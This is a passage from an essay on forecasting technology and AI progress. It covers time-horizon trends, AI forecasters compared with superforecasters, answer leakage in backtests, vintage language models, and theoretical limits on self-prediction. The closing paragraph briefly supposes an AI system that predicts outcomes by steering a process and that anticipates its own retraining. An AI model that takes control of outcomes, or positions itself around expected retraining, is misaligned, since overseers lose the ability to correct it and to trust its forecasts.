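| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, but that holds only while the trend stays the same. Here a forecaster has to decide whether progress sped up in 2024 or a short run of good results only makes it look that way. The fastest estimate of progress now seems too high. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and in May the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using the stricter measure of tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. New measurements may not settle the question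 soon, because METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its current tasks aren't hard enough to measure reliably above 16 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has been steadier. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so a jump on a single test has less effect. The best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimated a rate of about 15 points a year from data up to December 2025. Projecting from GPT-5's score at that rate gives 166 for September 2026, one point too low. This isn't quite a fair test, because the estimate used some data from after GPT-5's release.

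Epoch found a break in the index too, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The earlier rate must therefore have been about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 153 for September 2026, which is 14 points too low. Even an accurate forecast of the index would not show which tasks a system with that score can do, and the MATH forecasters had to predict something closer to that.

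## How well AI systems forecast distant events and discoveries

People and simple formulas made most of the technology forecasts described so far. Language models can now make them too, on almost any subject. Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 on its own did worse than human forecasters. A year later, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for information before forecasting, and it came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts this history and gives early scores from ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions about the future. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The general public scored 0.121, and the leading models scored between 0.122 and 0.136. AI systems have since roughly caught up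 with superforecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but there is very little evidence on how well they forecast decades ahead.

### How a language model makes a forecast

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried a system from the forecasting start-up FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had just launched a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system split the research among three subagents, read 16 websites, and answered 7% after five minutes. It explained that several unlikely things would all have to happen. Scientists would have to defeat more than 200 viruses after 50 years of failed vaccines, get the treatments through trials in time, and persuade people to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness.

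Many systems make several estimates and combine them. The simplest way is to average them. If *n* runs give probabilities *p*ᵢ with average *p̄*, and the outcome *o* is 1 or 0, then

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-o)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The averaged forecast therefore scores better than the runs do on average whenever they disagree. Suppose three runs give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the event happens. Their scores average 0.097, while the averaged forecast scores 0.09. But averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share, such as one they copied from the same news article.

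Developers can also correct a system that is regularly too timid or too confident. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1). Developers choose *a* and *b* to fit questions that have already resolved. Most of those questions had short horizons, so the same correction could be wrong for a forecast about 2040.

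The forecasting platform Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after a tournament in autumn 2025 and concluded that design choices like these matter much more once everyone uses a leading model.

### Results against human forecasters

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated records, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, better than every model's.

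By July 2026 the superforecasters' lead had gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final forecast. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, which is weaker support for parity because a small real gap could easily produce the same result. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

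The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the newer systems answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this statistically but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection to the word "parity" is fair.

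On market questions, a system can do well by copying the market. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with someone who repeats the market price. By 11 August, 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse, and none had done better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore mean only that both are about as accurate as the price.

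The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market and, going by its explanations, relied heavily on market data. The superforecasters did better. In September 2025, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But the Fed meets only eight times a year, so the test covers few decisions, and one correct forecast at 100% doesn't show that certainty was justified.

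AI systems have also done well in live contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The hundreds of entrants had to forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. The highest scores went to entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest.

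Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. That suggests either that the underlying language models account for most of a system's performance or that luck plays a large part in a single tournament.

| Test | Time until questions resolved | Human opponents | Result |
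|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | mostly short | superforecasters, from 2024 | no clear difference |
| Metaculus bot tournament, January–May 2026 | up to five months | ten professional forecasters, on 99 questions | professionals ahead |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | up to four months | anyone who entered | AIs first, second and fifth |

The humans in the cup may not have been the best available. Metaculus had run a harder test in the spring, with 173 bots and 297 questions, and its professional forecasters still beat the ten best bots. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would surpass these professionals by mid-2027.

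The systems' main advantage is how much they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system answered one question by interpreting Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The article also reports that these systems sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters make.

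### From weeks to decades

Researchers have measured how accuracy falls as the forecast horizon lengthens better for humans than for AI systems. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes in national borders. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range.

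No AI system has a long enough record to show how well it forecasts distant events and discoveries. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, but an entry typically appears there as soon as about ten days after submission. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Some ForecastBench questions concern dates up to ten years away, but the first ten-year questions will not resolve until 2034.

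Success at forecasting ten days ahead is weak evidence of success at forecasting ten years ahead, because they need different skills. Most prices and counts change little in a week, so a system can do well by looking up the latest value and how much it usually varies. The forecast about colds depended less on the past rate of infection than on whether a new treatment would work and whether people would use it.

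Even in 2040, the answer to the question about colds will be only weak evidence of how well the system forecasts. If the true chance was 2% and the system said 7%, its expected Brier score would be only (0.07 − 0.02)² = 0.0025 worse than if it had said 2%. It would take about 125 unrelated questions of this kind to detect a gap that small at two standard errors. Long-range questions are also often related, because a single breakthrough or war could change the answers to many of them.

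Long-range forecasts often depend on a chain of conditional questions, such as how many people would use a nasal spray if it passed its trials. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems were much worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers there are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This gives them a distribution of outcomes rather than the single outcome that real history provides. But Freeciv has fixed rules and a fixed list of technologies, so they can't use it to test whether a system would foresee a new kind of technology.

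The contests have the same limitation. Someone else thinks of the event, such as the hantavirus outbreak or the data-centre law, and the system only has to supply a probability. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions. That would be a step towards noticing possibilities nobody had listed. To test this, researchers would have to score which important events the models' questions missed, and the contests don't do this.

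### How a backtest can leak the answer

Testing long-range forecasts can take decades, so researchers often use backtests, which work like Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed, based on past ForecastBench questions, that a system was indistinguishable from superforecasters. The claim came eight months before the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity.

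Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such results can overstate forecasting ability because information from after the forecast date gets in. It can get in through training, as with the flu models, because a language model's training text may describe events after its stated cutoff, the date when that text is supposed to end. It can also get in through search. Even if a search engine returns only pages published before the forecast date, it may rank them by what later turned out to matter, and someone may have edited an old page since.

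The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2023 whether a person would walk on Mars before 2040. A backtest in 2026 can use only questions that have already resolved, so it could include this one only if someone had already walked on Mars. A system that noticed this could answer correctly without knowing anything about Mars. The problem is worst for long-range questions, because their deadlines have usually not passed.

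*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes a test that closes some of these routes. Its systems search a stored collection of documents instead of the live web, and they don't see the outcomes or the market prices, though a model could still have learned an outcome in training. For each of 230 events, each system makes four separate forecasts from each date. Comparing the dates can show how accuracy changes as an event approaches. The test uses a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so an even guess between two outcomes scores 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it would score under the more common version.

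### Models that stop in the past

Training a model only on old text is a surer way to keep it from seeing the answer. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, suggests training one on text up to 2019 and asking it about the next five years. With an earlier cutoff, researchers could test century-long forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 takes much less computation, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that this does not reliably suppress what the model knows about later events.

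Several language models have now been trained only on text from before a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. The training text for GPT-1900, a smaller model, ends at 1900.

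Both teams measured how surprising later events were to their models. A language model assigns a probability *P* to any piece of text, and the surprise per byte, or roughly per character, is

$$\frac{-\log_2 P}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

Luo and colleagues used short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. For the 1,744 events that passed their checks, they also asked the models what each event was and when it took place. A correct answer had to include the year and some detail that was not in the question. The table shows surprise for the base models and recall for versions trained to answer questions. Each extra bit of surprise halves the probability a model assigns to a description.

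| Model | Text ends | Surprise, events before cutoff | Surprise, events after cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

For TypewriterLM, a typical 100-character description of an event after 1913 has about 37 more bits of surprise than one of an earlier event, which makes it about 100 billion times less probable. With Llama 3.1, a modern model, surprise was no higher for the later events, so the difference is not simply due to later events being harder to describe. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test of Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

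This curve reflects changes in language as well as any decline in foresight over the eighty years. The descriptions contain words and names that did not exist before the cutoff, and a model will assign those a low probability even if it predicted the event. The levelling-off could mean that Talkie has no useful information about anything after the 1960s, or only that the language of the descriptions stopped becoming less familiar. The tests also include only events that happened. To show foresight, a model would have to assign a higher probability to descriptions of real events than to equally well-written descriptions of events that never took place.

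Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes the Talkie team's post for making claims about forecasting without the evidence others would need to reproduce them. Luo and colleagues have since tested the released model on a different list of events and also found a rise, so the criticism is partly out of date. It still applies to any claim that Talkie can predict. In responses reported by The Decoder, Talkie described a second world war as unlikely and wrote of steamships in 2026.

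### Finding the leaks

Collections of old text can contain later knowledge. Talkie's team wrote a program to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, yet Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The released model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its statements doubting that there would be another world war are therefore hard to interpret as forecasts, because its training data included a little information about that war.

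Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to a dating error in Harvard's catalogue, which may date a journal or official record by the year its series began. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a modern volume of the US House of Representatives' journal, which dates from 1789.

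Leaks can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions. Talkie's developers had a modern model, Claude, judge Talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this shapes Talkie's behaviour. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers that used words from a pre-1913 source and a short list of common words such as "the".

The recall test probably misses most leaked events. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events before 1913, which its training text was much more likely to cover. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its 0.1% recall of events after 1913 would mean that about 1.5% of them had leaked. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents and be harder to recall. A forecasting test should therefore exclude subjects on which the model has shown any knowledge from after 1913.

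### Recognising a discovery and proposing one

A historical model could show foresight about science in several ways, some much easier than others. It might rate a correct description of a later discovery as more plausible than a false one. It might reach the idea after someone gave it the crucial evidence. Or it might propose the idea without any hint, which is what forecasting a discovery would require.

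Levine and colleagues ask whether a model could arrive at inventions from after its training cutoff, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines Turing described in 1936. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? They propose these tests but report no results.

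Researchers tested whether Talkie could write programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its training cutoff. They gave it examples and allowed up to 100 attempts at each problem. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples. This is real generalisation, because Talkie had not been trained on anything like Python. But the researchers supplied both the language and the task, so the test is not evidence that Talkie could have foreseen programming.

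GPT-1900's developer has gone further towards a test in physics. The standard version of the model was trained on some text from after 1900, so the developer made a separate version without it. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes this version, which was trained only on earlier text, with extra training on physics books. The last stage of its training is "discovery RL", reinforcement learning that rewards good answers. If the reward depends on agreement with relativity or quantum theory, this stage can leak later discoveries into the model, because whoever designed the reward already knew what physicists found.

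The same problem can affect a single question. A physicist in 1900 faced many unexplained results, and most of them did not lead to relativity. Someone who gives a model only the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether has already chosen the right puzzle for it. In a fairer test, researchers would give the model a whole year's journals and ask which results would overturn existing theory. They would also have to count its wrong proposals, because ten thousand guesses may include a correct one that nobody could have picked out in advance.

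A failure would also be hard to interpret. TypewriterLM has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and it recalls few of the events described in its training text. If it can't derive general relativity, the model may simply be too weak, and a better forecaster could still have derived the theory from the same books.

### Predicting research directions and results

Modern models have done better at narrower questions about science. In 2020 Mario Krenn and Anton Zeilinger built a network of concepts from quantum physics papers, linking any two that had appeared together. They trained a neural network to predict which unlinked pairs would appear together in later papers. *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction in an exponentially growing knowledge network* (Krenn and colleagues, 2023) did the same for AI, with more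 than 143,000 papers and 64,000 concepts, and compared ten methods. The best of these used hand-chosen features of the network, such as how many neighbours two concepts shared.

This method can predict that researchers will combine two existing ideas, but not what they will find. It also can't predict concepts that aren't yet in the network. In the terms Taylor uses for evolution, it forecasts exploratory novelties but not transformational ones. Popular concepts eventually get linked to almost everything, so a method can also score well by predicting links to whatever is popular.

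Other researchers have asked language models to predict the results of studies. In 2024 Bradley Love and colleagues at University College London published BrainBench, a test that presents two versions of a neuroscience study's summary, one with the true result and one with an altered result. The models picked the true version 81% of the time on average, and human experts 63%. Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how participants had responded in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. Researchers have since run similar tests on machine-learning experiments.

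A laboratory could use these abilities to decide which experiments to run. But someone had already designed each study, and BrainBench also supplies the correct result as one of two options. Both tests therefore measure recognition rather than the ability to think of experiments, which is the hardest part of forecasting science in 2050.

### Outcomes that may stay out of reach

Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School argues that more capable AI won't make everything predictable. His working paper, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, criticises the idea that AI could make central planning of an economy feasible. Some outcomes, such as a coin flip, depend on too many variables to measure precisely enough. Others arise in systems whose parts influence one another, including groups of people. Whether two people fall in love may depend on their childhoods and that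 morning's weather. Sunstein's argument is about missing data, whereas Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict knowledge people have yet to acquire.

Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 teams used years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how their lives would turn out. The Regulatory Review says that, on his account, the models did only slightly better than chance. But the study itself, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, compared them with a simple model that used four variables. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than the simple model's, even though the teams had thousands of variables. This result can't show whether the lives were random or the surveys had failed to record what mattered.

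Sunstein accepts that an AI which knew "everything about everything" might predict even these outcomes, and that a strong system could give accurate probability ranges. He claims only that for some problems the ranges will never become narrow enough to be useful. This is hardly a failure for a coin flip, since 50% is the right forecast and a planner can predict the total of a million flips very closely. The claim matters more for a single election, invention or war.

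Nobody yet knows where the limit on forecasting accuracy lies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a 2010 study of sports and film takings, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% and 6%. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks the simple models may already have been close to the best possible. Alexander replies that the gain looks small only because of how the study measured it. In sport, adding the two teams' records to a model based only on which side was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved on that by another 0.4. Leagues also try to keep matches even, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans instead of levelling off just above them.

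Alexander expects the answer within a year or two. If AI forecasters keep improving on the same kinds of question, some of what looks like randomness today must be due to missing knowledge. If they level off, Sunstein's case will be stronger, but not proved, because the systems all rely on much the same news and could all miss what it leaves out. Either result would concern events a few months away. Where chaos limits forecasts, as with the weather, even a large improvement in forecasting months ahead could add very little to forecasts decades ahead.

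## Why a predictor cannot fully predict itself or a more capable system

Anyone who forecasts technology decades ahead has to forecast discoveries nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this is impossible in principle. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict that growth, and that therefore nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against theories such as Marxism, which claimed to have found history's laws.

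Popper's informal argument for the middle step is that if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He also claimed to have a proof, which he published in 1982. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof shows that "no scientific predictor—whether a human scientist or a calculating machine" can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

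Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel, he has already invented it, so nobody can invent it later as he predicted.

Both arguments apply only to the content of a discovery. A forecaster can still predict that a discovery will come, when it will come or what it will change. In 1990 a mathematician could have given a probability that someone would prove Fermat's last theorem by 2000 without any idea of the proof. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted that one ox would soon pull a load that then needed four.

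Even the content of a future discovery is sometimes available early, as a conjecture. Peter Higgs described a new particle in 1964, and physicists at CERN found it in 2012. In between, physicists knew what the discovery would be if it came, but lacked the evidence. Popper's argument rules out knowing such a result in advance, but a forecaster could still have given it a probability of 80%.

MacIntyre's example also assumes that the forecaster's own society has no wheels. A visitor who already knew about the wheel could watch people dragging logs and predict in detail what they would invent. In the same way, a more capable AI system might predict a less capable one's discoveries by making them first, but it couldn't predict its own discoveries this way.

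### A machine that does the opposite

Popper's claim about predictors can look like a matter of definition, since a result that a machine announces early is simply an earlier result. A diagonal argument goes further by constructing a case in which any forecast must be wrong. Take a machine with a red lamp and a green lamp. It reads a forecast of which lamp it will light, then lights the other. Let *f* be 1 if the forecast is green and 0 if it is red, and code the machine's action *a* in the same way. Then

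$$a = 1 - f.$$

A forecast is correct only if *a* = *f*, so *f* would have to be ½, which is neither red nor green. The machine can be as simple as a switch and some wire. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) describes a program that does the opposite of what is predicted about it, much as Contrary did with the halting checker, and concludes that no general predictor of agents can exist.

The argument works only if the machine gets the forecast before it acts. If the forecaster keeps her forecast secret, it can't affect what the machine does, and she may be right every time. She can also say correctly what the machine would do after reading each possible forecast, but she can't give it a correct forecast of its own next action.

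Publishing a probability helps against some machines. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability *p* of green. If the machine lights green with probability 1 − *p*, a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. But another machine could light green whenever *p* is below 0.5 and red otherwise. Then no forecast matches the true chance, and the Brier score is never better than 0.25. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can still stay calibrated in the long run, so that events she calls 50% likely happen about half the time, but only if she chooses her forecasts partly at random and the machine acts before the latest forecast is revealed. This calibration doesn't mean she can tell which lamp will light next.

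### Scriven's argument about secret forecasts

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that sealing the envelope is not always enough, because the person inside the forecast may be able to work out what it is. He imagined a predictor and a chooser who meet three conditions:

- The chooser picks rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
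- She cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets.
- She knows all the information he uses and has time to calculate what it implies before she chooses.

Suppose a predictor's information implies that the person he is predicting will take option A. She does the same calculation, sees that he must expect A, and takes B, so at least part of his information was false. If all his information is true, it can't imply any particular choice. He can guess, but he can't have good grounds for a forecast, even if he keeps it secret.

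Scriven pointed out that programmers could easily give a computer the same motive. He concluded that even if exact laws govern everything that happens, it doesn't follow that everything is predictable. Someone could still explain the choice afterwards.

A third person can predict both the chooser and the predictor if the chooser doesn't know what that person knows. Even if she does, she can defeat at most one fewer predictor than she has options, because each prediction she defies can rule out a different option. It is also safe to predict that she will do something other than what the predictor expects. With two options, this identifies her choice, but with a hundred it rules out only one.

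Scriven thought the chooser could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily. If the predictor forecasts that she will choose from the first half of the options *r*% of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. But this rule fails when *r* is 50, because the forecast comes true. To defeat every percentage, she would need a rule whose output jumps as *r* changes, like the stubborn machine's.

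The most damaging reply came in 1966. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, showed that Scriven had relied on a premise he never stated. To predict the chooser, the predictor has to work out what she will calculate, so the more she can calculate, the more he has to. She has to duplicate his calculation, so the more he does, the more she has to do. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other. If he takes *m* steps and she takes *k*, then

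$$m \ge k+1 \quad\text{and}\quad k \ge m+1,$$

which is impossible. Scriven's argument needs both of them to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

If only the predictor finishes calculating, his secret forecast of the chooser's decision is correct. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess, but that shows only that he needed a faster computer. For any given chooser, some predictor could calculate enough to predict her, and for any given predictor, some chooser could calculate enough to keep him from predicting her. It doesn't follow that a single chooser could do this to every predictor. Scriven could stipulate that the chooser has unlimited time, but then a predictor could have it too, and both would calculate forever unless it is possible for both to finish.

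Lewis and Richardson have the stronger argument in this exchange. Their reply suggests that a much faster system could secretly predict a slower one that was trying to avoid prediction, while two equally fast systems might both end up guessing. Their reply doesn't affect the case of the machine with the lamps, because that machine receives the forecast of its own behavior and hardly has to calculate anything.

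### Devices that infer one another

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives a limit on inference that more computing power can't remove. It defines an "inference device" as any physical system that someone can set up to address a question about the universe and that then answers yes or no. The definition covers predictors, instruments that observe the present, and records of the past. A device infers a quantity if, for every possible value, there is a setup in which the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

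Suppose two devices can each infer the other's answer, and that people can choose their setups independently. Write *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ for the answers, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Someone sets up the first device to answer "Will the second say yes?" and someone else sets up the second to answer "Will the first say no?" If both are correct, then

$$Y_1 = Y_2 \quad\text{and}\quad Y_2 = -Y_1.$$

No pair of answers satisfies both equations, so at least one device can't infer the other. By the same reasoning, no device can infer the opposite of its own answer, as in the earlier example of the machine with the lamps.

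Wolpert also defines strong inference, modelled on a universal computer's ability to run any program. One device strongly infers another if it can bring about any of the other's setups and still report the other's answer correctly. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not people can choose the devices' setups independently.

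These results assume almost nothing about physics, but they concern only whether correct predictions can be guaranteed. In the clash above, exactly one device is right in each history, so their success rates add up to 100%. Each could be right half the time, or one could always be right. If both devices instead answer "Will the other say yes?", both can say yes and be correct. Wolpert's theorem therefore allows one system to predict another perfectly, and two systems to predict each other well on most questions.

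### Verifying one's own horizon

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that no agent can verify in general how far ahead to trust its forecasts. He considers an agent with a consistent, computable system of reasoning that includes arithmetic, and a predictor of limited precision. The maximum horizon is the longest time for which the predictor's error stays within a chosen tolerance from every starting state. Ganguly's proposition is that the agent can't compute this horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

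He only sketches a proof. The agent would have to check its error at every future time, which he relates to the halting problem. But he also assumes that the error grows at least exponentially, as in the formula for the chaotic horizon. An agent that knew the constants in that formula could calculate a time by which the error must have passed the tolerance, and would not have to check any later time. So the difficulty would have to come from something else, perhaps from not knowing the constants or from having infinitely many starting states to check, but he doesn't develop either possibility into a proof.

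Even a complete proof would only rule out a method that works in every environment. An agent could still find how far ahead it can predict in a particular environment, or estimate this from its past errors. Huddleston and Bedford measured how a flu model's errors grew as its forecasts extended from three to twelve months ahead, without proving anything about the model. An AI system could do the same with its own forecasts, although the estimate would be reliable only while the process it was forecasting kept behaving as it had before.

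### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's reactions to a forecast can change whether it comes true. If depositors hear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, the bank may fail because of the forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for example when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and avoid it.

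Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast could be correct even though people respond to it. Let *P* be the published forecast and *R*(*P*) the outcome that follows. The forecast is correct if

$$R(P) = P.$$

A published forecast that matches the outcome it produces is called a fixed point. Suppose the share of people who adopt a new technology is 0.3 plus half of the published forecast, *P*. Setting *P* = 0.3 + 0.5*P* gives *P* = 0.6, so a forecaster who publishes 0.6 is right. If she publishes 0.9, adoption reaches only 0.75. If she publishes 0.3, it reaches 0.45. Publishing each result as the next forecast then gives 0.525, 0.5625 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time.

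A fixed point, meaning a forecast *P* that equals the resulting outcome *R*(*P*), must exist if the outcome always lies between 0 and 1 and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. This is because *R*(*P*) − *P* can't be negative when *P* = 0 or positive when *P* = 1, so it must be zero somewhere from 0 to 1. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once. The reasoning also holds when people react against the forecast. For example, if adoption is 0.9 minus half of the forecast, a forecast of 0.6 is correct. Accordingly, Grunberg (1986) says in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct public forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts.

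Scriven objected that people's reactions to a forecast can change abruptly, especially in elections. For example, a candidate might get 55% of the vote if the published forecast gives her 50% or less, but 45% if it gives her more, because some supporters switch once she looks likely to win. No published number would then be correct. He thought such a jump was plausible because the predicted winner changes at 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different obstacle. In his model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

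Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model can find it only if she knows how strongly people believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023) tries to relax this requirement in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. His model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. He finds that with a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how strongly people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not.

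The last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a forecast can be correct by causing what it predicts. If a trusted official can cause a bank run by predicting one and prevent it by predicting calm, either forecast would be correct, but the official would not learn what would have happened without it. Forecasts can have a milder effect on technology. From the 1990s, chipmakers planned their research around shared roadmaps based on Moore's law, which probably helped produce some of the predicted progress.

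### Predicting a process by steering it

A system with enough control over a process can predict it by deciding how it will turn out. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model of technology costs, yearly shocks add up, so forecast errors grow over time even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. If someone could see each shock and fully offset it the following year, only the latest shock would remain, however far ahead the forecast looked. For solar modules, this would reduce the typical error at twenty years from a factor of about 2 to about 16%.

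This works only if the controller can cancel the shocks and keep the same target for twenty years. If a rival is steering towards a different target, at least one of their forecasts will be wrong. The controller also has to predict its own future goals. An AI system that expects developers to retrain it may be better able to control next month's outcome than to predict the goals it will have next year.

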